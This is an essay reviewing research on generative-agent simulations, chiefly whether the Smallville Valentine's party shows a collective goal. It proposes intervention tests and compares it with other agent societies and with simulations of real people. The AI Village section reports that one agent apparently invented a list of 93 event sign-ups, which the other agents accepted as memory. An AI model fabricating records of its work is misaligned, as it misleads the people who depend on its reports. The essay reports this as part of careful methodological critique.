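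The helpers in the flu run also let the party go ahead with one guest. If they had intended the town to have a party, they could have come or pressed Isabella to move it to a safer day. They may have cared more about their health, so this does not refute the view that the party was the town's goal. But their help is no longer good evidence for that view, because they could just as well have helped as a favour to Isabella and then stayed away.

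### Four ways to tell the difference

As long as nothing goes wrong, a plan of Isabella's that others help with looks much like a goal they all share. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to interfere with the party and watch what the agents do.

| Change to the run | If the party is Isabella's plan | If the party is a collective goal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Isabella on the evening of the 13th | Some guests still come, find no host and return to their own plans | Others take over the preparations and the hosting |
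| Remove Isabella and close the cafe | Guests turn back one by one | Guests agree on another place and tell the rest |
| Erase one guest's memory of the party | The guest comes only if the party happens to come up again | Others notice and make a point of reminding the guest |
| Give another agent a rival party at the same hour | Guests divide according to whom they met and what they remember | Guests settle on one party, or get the hosts to combine them |

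In the first test, the researchers would have to check whether other agents took over Isabella's unfinished jobs, such as inviting the remaining neighbours and putting up the decorations. Attendance alone would not be enough, because an agent that already has "attend the party at Hobbs Cafe" in its plan will probably go whether or not Isabella still exists. Even a volunteer would not be conclusive evidence. Maria might carry on alone because she had promised to help, and the party would then have become her plan. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers removed Maria as well and someone else stepped in.

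Isabella has to be absent when the cafe closes, because otherwise she could move the party herself and tell everyone, and it would look as if the whole town had kept the goal. The researchers would also have to make sure that the agents noticed the closure. Since agents in the original run walked into shops after closing time, the software should probably block the door as well as describe the cafe as closed.

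Erasing a memory also takes some care, because the software stores plans and reflections as separate entries. Deleting Isabella's invitation would leave behind any entries the guest had already built on it, and the guest might then half-remember the party, as Tom did. The researchers would also need a comparison, because agents mention the party in ordinary conversation. They could count how often others bring it up with the guest who has forgotten and with a similar guest who has not. Klaus would be a poor choice for the guest who forgets, because Maria has her own reasons to remind him.

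A test with rival parties could give a misleading result. Two hosts who met might merge their parties simply because the agents are too agreeable to turn down a suggestion. Guests might also end up at the same party because its host had a busier workplace and had reached more of them. Giving the second party to someone at the pub with as many friends as Isabella would reduce this difference in reach. If guests who learned of the clash tried to resolve it for others as well as themselves, that would be strong evidence of a shared goal.

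Each test would need many runs. If the true chance of a takeover is p, then the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three runs produced no takeover, the chance of one could still be as high as 63 per cent. Ten such runs would lower that limit to 26 per cent, and thirty to about 10 per cent. A positive result would need fewer runs, because even one in which several agents divided up Isabella's work and replaced each other when necessary would be hard to explain by her plan alone.

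Park and colleagues made none of these changes. Their ablation removed memories only for the interviews after the run, when the other agents could no longer respond.

### The host who called it off

Isabella's two postponements in *Infected Smallville* come closer to the first test. She withdrew as host, and nobody held the party in her place. Eddy and Sam both treated the party as hers to reschedule. Eddy asked to be told of any new date but did not suggest one, and Sam, who had come for the party, did not try to gather the others.

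The program also fits this reading. Isabella's decision came from a prompt about her alone, so the agents had no chance to decide as a group before she called the party off, though they could have objected the next day.

It is still a weak test, because all 25 agents had read the same article, which gave the guests their own reason to stay at home. Several seem to have decided without knowing what Isabella had done. After the third run, Klaus said that he had planned to go to the party but stayed away because of the flu, and he did not mention that there had been no party. We can't tell whether agents like him would have replaced the host if they had still wanted to go out. A town with a collective goal might also have changed it from having a party to avoiding infection. Even without the flu, seeing no takeover in only two runs would be compatible with a takeover chance of up to 78 per cent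 in each run.

In the remaining flu run, by contrast, Isabella held the party and only one guest came. Her intention was not enough to fill the cafe, but a host's need for guests does not make the party a collective goal.

Gao and colleagues' failed coffee tasting is in some ways better evidence, though it is only one illustrative episode. No epidemic kept the guests at home, and every agent had a goal connected to the event, but no one organised the tasting in Isabella's place.

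The flu experiment would be much more informative if the researchers gave the article only to Isabella, which they could do because each agent gets its own prompt. She would probably still postpone the party in some runs and tell her customers in person, but they wouldn't know about the flu unless she mentioned it. If the party was only her goal, they should say they are sorry and go back to what they were doing, but if it was theirs too, somebody should suggest holding it at the pub and the others should turn up there.

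## Why did the party become the model for later claims of emergence?

The party became a standard example of emergent behaviour among AI agents, although nobody has yet run the tests that would distinguish a goal of the town from Isabella's own plan. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) trace the boom in simulations of this kind to a 2023 paper about an artificial world like The Sims, evidently Smallville. The party became the model partly because it makes a good story, and partly because anyone could watch a recording of it and change the simulation's program.

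### A story that fits in a sentence

One agent, Isabella, wanted to hold a party, word spread, and five other agents, a fifth of the town, came as guests. The share of the town that knew about the party rose from 4 to 52 per cent, counting Isabella. The story can be told without technical terms and supported with these two figures.

Hardly anyone retells the other results from the same run. News of Sam's campaign for mayor also spread, but the two-day simulation ended before any election, so there was no turnout to report. The number of agents who knew each other grew more than the number who had heard about either the party or the campaign, but that result is a statistic about pairs of agents and doesn't end in an event.

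Park and colleagues also told the story well. They listed what could go wrong (the host might forget to invite people, and the guests might forget the invitation or decide not to come) and then reported that the agents succeeded. This makes the party sound like an unlikely achievement, but the researchers had only a single run, so they could not estimate how likely it was.

A footnote in the paper links to a replay of the simulation and to the code. With the code, Yu's team could make the town cheaper to run and Choi's team could introduce flu into it. The replay did more for the party's fame, because a journalist could watch the characters without installing anything. But it shows the same run every time, so watching it again doesn't show what would happen in a second run.

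### What the press kept and what it dropped

In 2023 the culture magazine Document Journal wrote that "one agent suggested they throw a Valentine's Day party". It said the bots then invited people, arranged dates with one another and "debated on when to show up". But the researchers had written the intention to throw the party, its date and its hours into Isabella's memory. The article also does not mention Maria's crush on Klaus, the other seed the researchers acknowledge.

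The article explains that the researchers started each character with a paragraph about its relationships and goals. A careful reader could have guessed that the party came from one of these paragraphs. But the article also praises the agents for acting "without the need for outside prompts", which suggests that they came up with the party themselves.

Much of the party's reputation for emergence goes back to the paper's abstract, where the agents "ask each other out on dates" and "coordinate to show up for the party together at the right time". Readers could easily take coordinating on a time to mean debating one. The abstract also doesn't mention that Maria's crush on Klaus was written into her character description.

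Other accounts fell somewhere in between. Stanford HAI mentioned that the researchers had suggested the party, while Scientific American described Isabella's invitations as spontaneous.

When people forget the seed, a story about how news travels and how many agents act on it becomes a story about 25 programs that thought of having a party. That would be much better evidence of a goal that belonged to the group.

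### A murder witness and another crush

In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) tried to make generative agents cheaper to run and tested theirs with a murder mystery. They wrote into the agents' memories that Francesco had killed his business rival Ahmed the night before, and that Dmitri had seen Francesco running away with a bloody knife. In the scenario, Francesco tries to deflect suspicion, and his ally Marta may defend him. After 15 minutes of conversation, the agent playing the police officer named Francesco as the main suspect more than 60 per cent of the time, even in the hardest version, with nine agents. Picking one of the other eight at random would have been right about one time in eight.

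Dmitri's testimony has the same role in the mystery as Isabella's invitation had in the party. The researchers separately measured how likely the agents were to receive the testimony, store it and retrieve it in a later interview, and found that it could get lost at every step. They also reran the mystery with parts of the architecture removed, which Park and colleagues had not done with the party. The officer did much worse when the agents lacked a running summary of recent events, or when a plain list of memories replaced the system that condenses memories and discards repeats.

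In a second scenario, eight school students choose a club. Lorenzo starts out wanting to found an anime club, and Julian a soccer club. Yi knows little about anime but, like Maria, has a crush, in her case on Arjun, who likes anime. She chooses the anime club about 60 per cent of the time. Yi's best friend, Fatima, prefers music but chooses anime 56 per cent of the time. Aaliyah, who has no clear preference at first, chooses it 22 per cent of the time.

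These percentages are more informative than Klaus's single acceptance of Maria's invitation because they show how often a relationship goes along with a choice. Measuring the effect of the crush itself would also require running the scenario without it. The researchers supplied the crime, the witness and the agents' goals, although a caption describes the agents as solving the crime "spontaneously".

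### Twenty priests and a list of keywords

*Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera, describes much larger societies in the video game Minecraft. In a world of 500 agents, the team placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, in one village and gave them a strong motive to convert others. For more than two hours, the number of agents who talked about the religion kept growing as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

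The team counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that said it did not believe in the Spaghetti Monster would therefore count as a direct convert, and one that said it wanted spaghetti for dinner would count as an indirect convert. Agents could not lose their convert status, so the total could never fall. This accounts for part of the steady growth the report describes.

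The converts also only had to talk, so there is a count of who heard about the religion but no measure of action comparable to the five guests who came to the party. The results come from a single run, with no comparison run without priests.

The team used a language model to pick out popular themes in the conversations of agents in the same world, and found that agents in one town often discussed the environment while those in another liked pranks. These local fashions are better candidates for emergence than the religion because nobody had planted them. But the team had also used a language model to generate the agents' personalities, and a town might prefer pranks because more pranksters happened to live there.

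*Project Sid*'s experiment on taxes is much better controlled. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that required them to deposit about 20 per cent of their possessions in a community chest, while three others campaigned for or against taxation. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the agents voted to cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and payments fell to 9 per cent. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed the same despite the campaign. This suggests that the change in the law, not just the campaign, altered what the agents paid. The researchers ran each condition four times.

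The designers supplied the institutions here too. A special agent managed the vote, and a signal marked when everyone had to pay, much as Isabella's seed set the party's hours. The report concedes that its agents cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing, because they run on models that have already learned about both.

### A real gathering in a park

In June 2025, AI agents in the AI Village held an event for people. The AI Village is a project in which several companies' models use computers, talk in a shared chat and pursue a goal that people give them. The main account of the event is AI Digest's summary, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, titled after the agents' goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and the page has a notice that it may contain inaccuracies.

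About 25 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for an interactive science-fiction story and voted on what should happen at each turn. One slide was missing some of its text, and Claude Opus 4 rewrote it while the audience waited.

People helped the agents a great deal. The agents spent weeks asking about venues until Adam, one of the organisers, told them to choose a public park and focus on getting people to come. After dozens of attempts had produced links that didn't work, users taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Two days before the event, the agents had eight sign-ups and nobody to run it in person, and a volunteer named Larissa Schiavo took on that role.

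When one venue fell through, the agents tried another, as a group with a goal should. But the organisers had given every agent the same goal, so it didn't have to spread from a single host, and a person had to end the search for a venue. The guests were also people, so attendance depended on how people respond to an invitation from AI agents, which the Smallville run did not study.

A false belief did spread among the agents. They thought they had a list of 93 contacts and spent hours looking for the file. Adam eventually told them that one agent had probably made up the sign-ups and the others had all recorded them as memories.

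### A social network without a host

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that most of the site's agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools, and that each can register with or without a link to a human operator. What an agent brings to the site therefore comes from its owner's instructions, its other work and its language model. No researcher has a list of these influences, whereas Smallville's researchers knew they had given Isabella the idea for the party.

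*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. The homepage had already shown more than 2.8 million registered agents when the site had fewer posts, so at most about 7 per cent of registered agents were active by the paper's count. The paper finds many of the statistical patterns known from human communities, along with some that seem peculiar to agents.

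Researchers disagree about whether the agents' activity on Moltbook is social behaviour. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted each community's norms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looks instead for sustained exchanges between the same agents. It concludes that the activity is either "a thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online or a kind of social life very unlike ours. Both findings could be right, because an agent can copy a forum's style and seek approval without having a long conversation.

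Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, mention reports that Moltbook's agents had spontaneously produced governments, economies and a religion. Such reports are hard to assess without knowing what people did. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that the site has no human users, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* refers to continuing debates about human presence and how to verify that a member is an agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report by the company Wiz titled "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". If a person could have written the religion's founding text or told an agent to write it, the religion is poor evidence that agents invent religions.

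### The cases side by side

| Case | What people supplied | What they counted | Control | Repeats | Human help during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville party | Isabella's plan, Maria's crush and 25 paragraphs | 12 others heard, 5 came | None for the party | One original run | None |
| Lyfe Agents' murder mystery | The crime, a witness, memories and goals | The officer's success rate and the spread of the testimony | Versions with parts removed | Yes, with averages | None described |
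| Project Sid's religion | 20 priests with a motive to convert | Agents who used certain words | None | One run | None described |
| AI Village gathering | The same goal for every agent | About 25 guests, with a target of 100 | None | One event | Instructions, technical help and a volunteer host |
| Moltbook | Whatever each owner gave an agent | Posts, comments and replies | Only comparisons with human sites | One site, several analyses | Unknown |

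Only the murder mystery, with at most nine agents, has both a control and repeated runs. One reason is that Kaiya and colleagues could afford to run the same scenario again. They put the cost of their agents at about 50 US cents per agent per hour, which they estimate is 30 to 100 times cheaper than Smallville's.

Simulating many agents does not replace running the simulation more than once. The 500 agents in *Project Sid* all lived in one world and influenced one another, so a chance meeting between an early priest and a very talkative villager could have affected hundreds of them. That world provides only one observation for estimating how far a religion usually spreads, just as Smallville provides only one for estimating how many guests usually come to the party.

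### Is looking human enough?

Social scientists argued about this long before language models. An agent-based model such as Schelling's gives each simulated person some simple rules and lets a pattern develop. Larooij and Törnberg recount critics' objection that modellers chose the rules themselves and could adjust them to fit almost anything. Even a model that produces the right pattern shows only one way the pattern could arise, and the real cause may be different.

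Language models make the individual agents much more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that they may make the older problem worse. Nobody can fully trace why a model gives a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Models tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they portray a social group. A model may also have been trained on accounts of the events it is supposed to simulate, and may reproduce those accounts instead of generating the events through the agents' interactions.

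The two reviewed 35 papers and recorded how each had checked its simulation. Some papers had more than one main method. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of people or language models, 14 on resemblance to well-known social patterns, and 12 on comparison with data from people. The original Smallville paper falls under the first two methods, and *Lyfe Agents* and *Project Sid* fall under only the second. None of the three compared its results with human data.

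A simulation can easily resemble a known pattern. Itkin's two simple rules also produce the familiar result that news spreads among friends and some guests don't turn up. Such a resemblance can hide large differences in the size of an effect. In one simulation of Reddit in the review, agents followed other users' likes and dislikes, but more strongly than people do.

Li and Tao object to researchers drawing conclusions about societies from how lifelike their agents seem. An agent can sound exactly like a voter or a patient and still make decisions in a way that no voter or patient does. They add that much of what happens in a society depends on the surroundings, such as who sees what, who acts first and what each person knows at the start. They want researchers to specify these conditions as part of the model, in a form that others can check.

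Smallville illustrates their second point, since Isabella's job in a busy cafe gave her many chances to invite people.

Li and Tao also criticize researchers for presenting a few selected conversations as evidence and saying little about how results vary from run to run. In the case of the party, Park and colleagues avoided the first problem by interviewing all 25 agents and counting the answers, but they had no second run for comparison.

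Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the method in the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Michael Bernstein, who also worked on Smallville, is a co-author. Park's group later cited the paper, among others, for uses such as trying out a survey or an intervention before involving real people.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because how much checking a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg use a definition of validity that requires a model to be accurate enough for its intended use. A simulation that is sometimes wrong may still help a designer find obvious problems with a new forum, since real users will test the forum later. A government that wants to know how many people will obey a quarantine needs an accurate estimate. Smallville's researchers wanted believable characters and tested for that. The party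 becomes weak evidence when others use it to show how real groups behave or what groups of AI agents will do in general.

### From invented neighbours to real people

John Lin is fictional, so there is no right answer against which to check a simulation of what he would do. Park has since turned to simulating real people, who can be asked what they would do. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They also answered survey questions, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later.

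The researchers then put what they knew about a person into a prompt and had a language model answer as that person. They removed the answers it was supposed to predict. An earlier analysis used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the results were:

| Basis for the answer | Agreement with the person's own answer |
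|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People do not always give the same answer twice, so 79.5 per cent is a more sensible target than 100. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about 65 per cent of the gap between the result from the basic facts alone and that target.

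The results for paragraphs are the most interesting for Smallville, because its characters also started with only one paragraph each. When the model answered the survey using paragraphs that people had written about themselves, it did hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Its answers also leaned towards what it would predict from the person's age, gender, race and politics. The survey measured opinions, not behaviour at parties, and Smallville's agents gathered memories during the simulation. Still, characters who seem like individuals to the reader may mostly be typical people who have been given names and jobs.

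Park, Percy Liang and Bernstein have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. The researchers disclose this and say they collected the data before the company existed, though they revised the paper afterwards.

### Accurate guests, wrong party

Good predictions about individuals can still add up to a bad prediction about a group. Suppose a model has to predict which of the twelve agents who heard about Isabella's party will come. If it predicts that none will, it is right about seven of the twelve, or 58 per cent, but it predicts an empty cafe when five agents actually came.

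Park, Zou and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in their whole sample. They measured eight distortions, and for each one they calculated how much of the error the richer information removed:

share removed = (value from basic facts − value from rich information) / (value from basic facts − value from people)

One distortion was that simulated people differed from one another too little. When the model had only basic facts, the spread of their answers was 0.70 times the spread among the real participants. With interviews and survey answers it rose to 0.87, which removed 57 per cent of the shortfall. The median reduction across all eight distortions was 53.5 per cent, and none disappeared.

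One remaining distortion is that the simulated people in the five experiments responded too strongly to what the researchers changed. The typical effect was 8.2 times as large as in the real participants when the simulations used basic facts, and still 4.9 times as large when they used the richer information. In the flu re-run of Smallville, a newspaper article nearly emptied the cafe. We can't infer from five experiments on other subjects how people would react to that article, but the results are a reason to expect that a real cafe would have stayed fuller.

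The games come closest to social life, since players decide whether to trust a partner or contribute to a common fund. The interviews did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with basic facts, 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money.

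Even in the games, each simulated person answered alone, so none of them passed on news, made a friend or changed its mind after a conversation. The study therefore cannot show whether a town of such agents would spread an invitation as real neighbours do.

To check that, researchers would need a real group that agreed to take part, such as the residents of a student dormitory. They could interview everyone, record who knew whom, and ask one resident to plan a party and invite people only in person. Afterwards they would find out who had heard about the party, from whom, and who came. They could then simulate the same dormitory many times and see whether the real results fell within the range of the simulated ones. Several dormitories would be better than one, because a single real party, like a single simulation, is only one run.
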